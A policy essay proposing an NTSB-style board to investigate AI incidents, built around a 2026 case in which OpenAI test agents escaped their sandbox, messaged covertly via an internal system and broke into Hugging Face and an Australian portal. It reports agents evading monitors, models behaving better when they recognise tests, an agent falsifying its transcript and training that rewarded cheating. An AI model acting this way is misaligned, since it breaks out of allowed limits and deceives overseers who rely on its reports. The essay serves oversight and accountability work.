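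Recommendations would be easier to follow up in AI because there are few leading developers. The NTSB deals with thousands of recipients, but an AI board could send the same recommendation to every leading developer and publish their replies together. A company that refused a recommendation its rivals had accepted would have to explain why. Congress could add to this pressure by requiring developers to reply within 90 days, as the Secretary of Transportation must for NTSB recommendations. These measures would not reach the thousands of businesses that deploy the models, so the board would often need developers to pass changes on to them.

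Developers can also make some changes very quickly. OpenAI started to undo the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users on the day it noticed the problem. In aviation, even a new maintenance instruction can take years to complete. After a seaplane crash near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killed ten people in September 2022, the NTSB did not close its three recommendations to the manufacturer until April 2026, after the company had revised a manual and warned operators about unapproved parts. But a developer could easily remove a safeguard in a later software update without anyone outside noticing, so a board would have to check again after it closed a recommendation.

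### Making a fix outlast the model

If developers took as long as aviation does to carry out recommendations, most of the models concerned would be retired before the changes were made. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system in January 2026, and by November METR was testing a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The NTSB marks recommendations that events have overtaken as "Closed, no longer applicable". A developer could ask for a recommendation to be closed this way every time it retired the model concerned, even if the next model failed in the same way.

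A board's recommendations can stay useful after a model is replaced if they change the developer's practices instead of just that model. Better monitoring or stricter rules for restarting a test can also protect people from the next model. Extra training to correct one model's behaviour may have to be repeated, because the developer may train the next model on different data and with different rewards. A system prompt that works on the old model may also have less effect on the new one.

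It is hard to confirm that a behaviour has changed if a model can tell when it is in a test. Suppose it breaks a rule in 5 percent of runs, except when it recognises a test, when it always behaves. If it recognises half the tests, the measured failure rate is:

(1 − 0.5) × 5% = 2.5%

If further training does nothing except make the model recognise 90 percent of tests, the measured rate of rule-breaking falls from 2.5 percent to 0.5 percent. The developer could then report an 80 percent improvement, even though the model is just as likely as before to break the rule in real use.

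In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. In their tests, covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

Records of real use provide a better check. If a problem occurred 100 times in a million ordinary tasks before a fix and 40 times in a million similar tasks afterwards, chance would be very unlikely to explain the drop. Few laboratory tests include that many tasks. The evaluator would need to draw the sample without the developer's help and count failures in the same way both times. This method works only for failures that can be detected in the transcripts and that occur often enough to compare. For rare and dangerous failures, it is safer to check the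 barriers around the model, since they should work however the model behaves.

### Sharing lessons with rivals and not with attackers

A recommendation can expose a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Security researchers have long dealt with this by telling the company first. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI board could announce the failure and its recommendation immediately, but withhold the exact instructions that triggered the failure until the developer had fixed the problem or a deadline had passed.

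The board would need to warn other developers too. In 2023 researchers found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of openly available models often worked on ChatGPT and other companies' chatbots. Publishing the details of a flaw when only one developer had fixed it could therefore put other developers' users at risk. Open-weight models pose a further problem because developers cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. The board might have to keep some details confidential for as long as those copies remained useful to attackers. It should not be as secretive about failures such as the attack on Hugging Face, where other companies mostly need to know how the agents behaved and why staff missed the warnings.

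Competition law is a smaller obstacle to sharing safety information than it may seem. Telling a rival that a monitor failed is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but discussing prices or agreeing to delay new products could. US airlines have pooled safety data since 2007 through a programme run by the non-profit MITRE, which hides the airline each record came from. A 2015 US law protected companies from antitrust claims when they exchanged information about cybersecurity threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities in their models.

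A board could further reduce the legal risk by acting as a go-between. Developers would report failures to the board, which would remove commercial details and publish the lesson. If several developers then delayed a release, each would be responding separately to a public recommendation, which is legally safer than agreeing privately with competitors. The board could also require developers that had not had the failure to check for it, rather than let them decide whether a rival's failure was relevant.

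### A sample recommendation

GovAI's brief asks policymakers to check that developers fix their failures. After the attack on Hugging Face, a recommendation that made this possible might look like this:

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Addressee | The chief executive of OpenAI |
| Reason | On 27 June 2026 staff let a test continue after an alert that agents were using an internal system as a message board |
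| Action | Stop a test automatically when agents communicate outside approved channels or reach systems outside the test. Restart it only when someone outside the team running the test has approved this in writing |
| Deadline | Reply within 30 days and finish within 90 |
| Test of completion | An evaluator chosen by the board stages 60 breaches without warning. The monitoring stops the test within ten minutes every time, and nobody restarts a test without approval |
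| Recheck | Before the next more capable model begins long agent tests, the evaluator repeats the exercise with messages that the new model has written to avoid detection. The recommendation stays open until OpenAI passes |

The number of staged breaches matters. A system that missed one breach in 20 would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all 60:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

Ten breaches would be far too few, because the same system would catch all of them about 60 percent of the time.

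The recheck asks the new model to evade the monitor, so it matters less whether the model recognises the test. The model could still do badly on purpose, so the evaluator should also write some of the hidden messages. The board would send the same recommendation, and the same reason for it, to the other leading developers, since their staff could misread a similar alert.

OpenAI might object that automatic stops would waste a lot of computing time, because one false alarm could interrupt thousands of agents. It could offer to isolate only the agents involved instead. The NTSB accepts alternatives that meet the same objective, and an AI board could accept this one if it passed the same 60 trials. Stopping or isolating agents would not make them less inclined to break out, so the board would need a separate recommendation about the training that had rewarded cheating.

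## Who should investigate AI incidents

No public body could have sent OpenAI that recommendation after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September 2026 Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, wrote in The Guardian that no government agency had both the authority and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had OpenAI's consent. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they want a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR.

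Such a body would need an act of Congress and probably a few years to start work. Several other organisations already have some claim to the job, and some people in Washington think they make a new body unnecessary.

### Auditors and the White House task force

In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire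 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). So the auditors may start work before anyone has agreed on what they should check.

An auditor is most useful before anything goes wrong. In June, one at OpenAI could have run a drill to check whether an alert about agents using an internal system as a message board reached someone with the authority to stop the test. After an attack, the same auditor would be in a weak position to investigate, because the company hires it, pays it and controls its access, and a voluntary accord cannot make the company publish the auditor's findings. An auditor that had approved the company's controls would also have a stake in how people explained the failure, much as a regulator does when an aircraft it approved fails.

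Two weeks before the accord, a coalition led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate to require independent audits. It warned that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

The task force could receive reports quickly. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Two senators wrote to its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, urging him to take a comprehensive approach (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). Clayton can call on the intelligence agencies' technical staff, which would help if a foreign government might be behind an attack. If the reporting process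 had existed in July and both companies had used it, officials could have compared Hugging Face's description of its unknown attacker with OpenAI's alerts.

But the task force exists on the president's authority, and a president cannot give it subpoena power by executive order. It also has no evident duty to publish, and a later president could end it as easily as the Department of Homeland Security ended the Cyber Safety Review Board.

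Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which has about 35 staff and is funded by donations, have so far produced the most informative public accounts of these incidents. Everything they learn depends on a contract with the developer.

### Congress and the states

Congressional committees can subpoena almost anyone in the country. On 31 July, in Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), more than 40 organisations urged Congress to use that power. They asked it to open an investigation immediately and to consider whether frontier AI needs stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight, but they did not ask for a standing board. On the same day, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI to brief them on why it had not detected the attack in real time.

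House Democrats were in the minority, so they could request information but not compel anyone to provide it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a subcommittee, had more power to get answers. He demanded internal records and responses to 16 questions by 1 October, according to *US Senate Investigates OpenAI After Internal AI Model Escapes Sandbox*. At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised to start their own investigations from January, as Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

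Congress can investigate failures well. After two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the House transport committee spent 18 months on an inquiry, collected about 600,000 pages of records and showed how Boeing and the FAA had let a dangerous design through. Congress then changed the law on aircraft certification. But accident boards in Indonesia and Ethiopia were already working out what had happened to the aircraft, and nobody with legal powers is doing that for AI. A committee could have demanded the messages in which OpenAI's staff decided to let the June test continue, but it would have struggled to analyse 1,300 transcripts because committees employ few people who can do that work.

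*How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), a brief for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, recommends that the government evaluate systemic failures to inform meaningful regulation. Congress is better placed than a board to handle the regulation, since it can write it. It is less reliable as a permanent investigator, because its priorities and committee chairs change with elections. According to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026), a new House caucus plans to gather developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers after incidents. These briefings may help members ask better questions, but a caucus cannot subpoena anyone.

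State attorneys general have acted faster. Fifteen of them jointly told OpenAI to preserve its records and halt its internal hacking tests, and Alabama's attorney general then subpoenaed the company, according to *Alabama Subpoenas OpenAI Over Cybersecurity Model Sandbox Escape and Hugging Face Breach*. Several states had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June over possible harm to chatbot users, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

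The demand to preserve records may help every later investigator. But attorneys general are building a legal case rather than looking for every cause, and fifty states could send overlapping sets of questions.

### Giving the job to an existing agency

At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked where existing laws fall short before Congress writes new ones. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that the commission can already investigate developers' security practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, according to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. That section prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC has more than 1,000 staff and can compel documents, so it could have asked why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. But the commission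 would have been looking for a violation. A settlement would bind OpenAI, and Google might learn very little from it about how to avoid the same failure.

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over AI models than any American agency. Under the EU AI Act it can demand documents, examine a model through technical access that may include source code, appoint independent experts and recommend fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. It had more than 125 staff in 2025. Its authority over the Hugging Face attack is less clear, because the act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the attacking agents used an unreleased model. The office would also have a regulator's usual conflict of interest, because a serious incident might show that the rules it enforces are inadequate.

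Another possibility is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards institute. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. It works with developers by agreement. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that a draft bill from June 2026 would establish the center in law and put it in charge of developing standards. A bill published by Senator Warner's office (2026) would set up an AI Risk Board inside a Commerce Department institute, in a section on testing models before release. Neither bill is mainly about investigating failures.

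NIST does have experience with investigations. After the World Trade Center collapsed, Congress passed a 2002 law, modeled partly on the NTSB, that gave NIST the power to investigate building failures and issue subpoenas. NIST used that law after an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed in 2021 and killed 98 people. Congress could extend the same arrangement to AI without creating an agency. But NIST's investigations are slow, and in 2025 it did not expect to report on Surfside until 2026. NIST is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology companies, so a harsh report on one of them would embarrass the investigators' own department.

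Existing boards should keep responsibility for AI failures in their own fields. The NTSB already investigates crashes in which software was driving, and England's health care investigators could examine a hospital chatbot that gave dangerous advice. These investigators know far more about braking distances or hospital wards than an AI board would. But the same model might fail in a car, a clinic and a chemical plant in the same month, and three boards working separately could each treat it as a local problem. None of them would have had authority over the attack on Hugging Face. An AI board could lend specialists to the other boards and keep a shared record of which model was involved in each case.

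### Bills for a new board

On 24 September Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the fullest proposal so far, a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Under the bill, as described in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the president would appoint five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. It would examine attacks, near misses and gaps in federal oversight, but would not assign fault or liability.

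This is close to the NTSB's design, but the board would review only hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, so Hugging Face arguably qualifies, but OpenAI's lawyers could contest that. A chatbot that encouraged a suicide would be outside the board's remit. The board would also coordinate with the secretary of commerce, and the law would need to make clear that this does not require the secretary's permission.

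Arnold and Llerena's proposal covers serious AI incidents in general. To reassure developers, it would allow investigations only when clear triggers are met, protect some confidential information, put one agency in charge and limit each investigation to the incident itself. Congress should be careful with that last condition, because a badly drafted law could prevent investigators from asking whether an incident is part of a pattern. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded that question about the attack.

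A second bill to create a cyber and AI review board followed in November, this time with support from both parties (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

Most of the other bills rely on audits, reports or penalties:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also create a confidential channel for reporting incidents and displace parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, but it has no protection for whistleblowers, as a LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out.
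- The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports within 15 days and the preservation of model weights. It generally excludes incidents during structured testing, so the attack that prompted it might not qualify for a shutdown order, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*.
- A third House bill would have the Commerce Department accredit security auditors, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Representative Lieu's office.
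- The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors published in outline in November, would add civil penalties for developers and channels for working with outside researchers, Johnson reports.
- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and others would ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Such a department would be a regulator, so it would make a separate investigator more necessary.

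Congress had passed none of these by early December. Any bill it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so supporters of a board would have to propose it again in the next Congress.

### How the options compare

| Investigator | Power to compel | Independence | Expertise | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-profit evaluator under contract | None | Depends on terms the developer accepts | High, but few staff | Days, if the developer agrees |
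| Auditor under the accord | None | Low, since the developer hires and pays it | Unproven | Fast, because it is already on site |
| White House task force | None | Low, since it answers to the president | Can draw on intelligence agencies | Fast to hear of an incident; may never publish |
| Congress | Strong, if the committee's majority agrees | High from developers, low from party politics | Low | Letters within days, reports in a year or more |
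| State attorneys general | Strong | High from developers, but they are building a case | Hired as needed | Weeks to issue a subpoena, years to finish a lawsuit |
| EU AI Office | Strong for models on the EU market | High from developers, but it is also the regulator | Moderate | Untested |
| Unit in a US agency | Only if Congress grants it | Depends on the parent department | Moderate | Perhaps a year to set up |
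| Existing sector boards | Strong within their sector | High | High on the sector, low on AI | A year or more per major report |
| New federal board | Strong, under both main proposals | High, if the law protects it | Must be hired | Perhaps two years to set up, then days to respond |

A new board seems best in the long run but would take the longest to start. Congress could shorten the wait by first giving NIST's investigators authority over AI and setting a date in the law to move them to a separate agency. The NTSB had a similar start, spending its first years inside the Department of Transportation.

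Whichever body investigates AI incidents needs the power to compel cooperation, even if it seldom uses it. In January 2023 an American Airlines jet crossed an active runway at New York's JFK airport, and another airliner had to abandon its takeoff. The three American Airlines pilots refused to give recorded interviews, and their union argued that recordings make witnesses less candid. The NTSB subpoenaed them, according to Flying's *NTSB Subpoenas American Crew Involved in Near-Collision at JFK*. The union may have been right about candour, but without subpoena power the NTSB would have had to let the pilots decide whether to be recorded.

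### The case against a new board

Burlison objects that a new law might duplicate old ones, and the objection has some force. But the existing laws have a gap. Johnson notes that criminal liability under the main federal computer-crime law requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and in many of the 2026 cases no human asked an agent to break in. Even a law without that gap would mostly help a court decide whether to punish someone. Duplication among investigators is a more practical worry. Arnold and Llerena would address it by giving one agency priority, as the NTSB has over most other federal agencies.

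Burlison also doubts the value of a regulation that takes two or three years to write, since the technology will have changed by the time it takes effect. This is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against a board, because the power to collect evidence does not depend on the type of machine. Congress wrote the NTSB's basic powers in 1974, and they were sufficient for investigating a self-driving car in 2018.

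Chilson told the hearing that the attack on Hugging Face and others like it "trace back to human decisions". People designed the test environment, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and he thinks the law should hold them responsible if they were careless. The NTSB would agree that the attack traces back to human decisions. A court would ask whether it was reasonable to let the June test continue. A board would also ask why it seemed reasonable to the people on call, and whether staff at other companies would do the same.

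Cost is easier to estimate. The NTSB's 2026 budget request works out at about $352,000 per employee. Suppose an AI board had 80 staff at that rate, paid 40 technical specialists an extra $250,000 each, and spent $400,000 on computing for each of ten major investigations a year:

80 × $352,000 + 40 × $250,000 + 10 × $400,000 ≈ $42 million

That is less than a third of what the NTSB asked for. It could still be a waste, since the evidence that boards reduce accidents is weak. Congress could limit that risk by funding the board for, say, six years and requiring an outside evaluation before renewing it, though developers could then lobby over the renewal.

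Many causes of AI incidents last longer than the models involved, so a board could learn from one case to the next even though developers replace their models every few months. Staff misread alerts, and training rewards shortcuts, in ways that could recur with the next model and at the next company. An investigator who had already seen an agent falsify its transcript at one developer would know to look for it at another. A board might still have too few comparable cases, unlike aviation investigators, who see the same engine on hundreds of aircraft over decades. If serious cases were rare, its staff could study near misses.

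The objections about capture and leaks are harder to answer, because a board would need people from the industry and would hold the secrets of competing developers. Recusal, waiting periods and reading sensitive documents at the developer's offices would reduce both risks, but not remove them. The present arrangement has the same problems, with less protection. METR also recruits from a small field, and attackers have already stolen one of its keys.

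### Hiring people whom developers want

The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. OpenAI's share awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. No government will match that, and an extra $250,000 for each specialist would close only part of the gap.

A public body that investigates AI incidents may not have to match developers' salaries to recruit experts. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, well below what developers pay, yet it recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Some researchers will take a large pay cut for work they think matters, particularly if they have already made money elsewhere. They are less likely to do so if they must also use old computers and wait a year for a security clearance.

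Congress could narrow the pay gap by exempting an AI board from the ordinary federal pay scale, as it has done for bank regulators. Federal agencies can also borrow university staff for two years, renewable to four, while the university continues to pay some or all of their salary. A board could do both, using permanent staff for continuity and borrowed researchers for recent knowledge of how developers train models.

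Shares are a harder problem than salaries. A former OpenAI researcher who still held the company's stock could not investigate OpenAI under the federal rule on financial interests, and probably could not investigate its closest competitors. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Federal law lets officials postpone capital gains tax when they sell assets to avoid a conflict, but those who could not find a buyer would have to wait or work on cases where their shares posed no conflict.

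The board also does not need dozens of people who could train a frontier model. The NTSB employs people who can tell when an engine maker's explanation does not fit the wreckage, even if they could not design the engine, and gets other expertise from the parties to the investigation and outside laboratories. At an AI board, perhaps ten specialists in training and interpretability could work with a larger group who know computer forensics, statistics, psychology and how organisations fail. This larger group would be easier to hire, and several of the most important questions about the Hugging Face attack, such as why nobody understood the June alert, concern the organisation more than the model.

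AI models can do some of the reading, as they did for the METR and Redwood investigators, and a board could use models from several developers.

### When an incident crosses borders

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of this in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI did not tell his government until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox, Johnson reports.

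Had this been an air crash, Annex 13 would have put Australia in charge and given the other countries involved defined roles. AI has no such treaty, and the roles do not map neatly:

| State's role in aviation | What it does | Nearest equivalent in AI | In the Australian case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occurrence | Opens and leads the investigation | Country where the harm happened | Australia |
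| Registry | Leads if the crash was outside any state's territory | None, because no country registers models as it does aircraft | None |
| Operator | Explains how the airline flew and maintained the aircraft | Country of the company running the agent | United States |
| Design | Explains why the aircraft works as it does | Country where the developer trained the model | United States |
| Manufacture | Supplies the records of how this aircraft was built | Country of anyone who later modified the model | None that is publicly known |

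Almost everything an Australian investigator of an AI incident would need is in the United States. The same is true when an American-built airliner crashes in Australia, but the NTSB can send a representative who brings advisers from the manufacturer. The United States has no equivalent board for AI. Creating one would help foreign victims as well as American ones, which gives other countries a reason to want it.

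Deciding where an AI incident happened can also be difficult. An agent operated from California might use a rented server in Ireland to attack a German company whose customers live in twenty countries. If an update makes a chatbot worse at recognising a suicidal user, people may be harmed almost everywhere at once. Separate investigations led by every affected country would leave the developer's engineers overstretched. If the developer's country always led, most cases would go to the United States or China, whose governments have a large stake in their own companies. A reasonable rule would give the lead to the country with the most serious harm, allow it to hand the case over if it lacks the staff, and give every other affected country the right to see the evidence and comment on the draft report.

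Rivals can work together on these terms. After a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in 2022, the NTSB sent a team, and its laboratory in Washington helped recover data from the flight recorders. China led the investigation and has still not published a final report, so a treaty can get countries to cooperate in establishing the facts without ensuring that the findings are published. Cooperation would be harder with AI, because a foreign representative would be asking to see technology that both governments regard as a military asset. An American investigator, for example, would be unlikely to get the training records of a Chinese model.

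A treaty will take time. Governments signed the Chicago Convention in 1944 but did not adopt Annex 13 until 1951. Countries that already have AI institutes could make smaller arrangements sooner, starting with a list of contacts. Each country would name one office to receive reports of AI incidents at any hour, and developers would have to report incidents to it. Australia would then have heard about the breach from a person instead of from a message in an inbox, though still only after OpenAI had noticed it.
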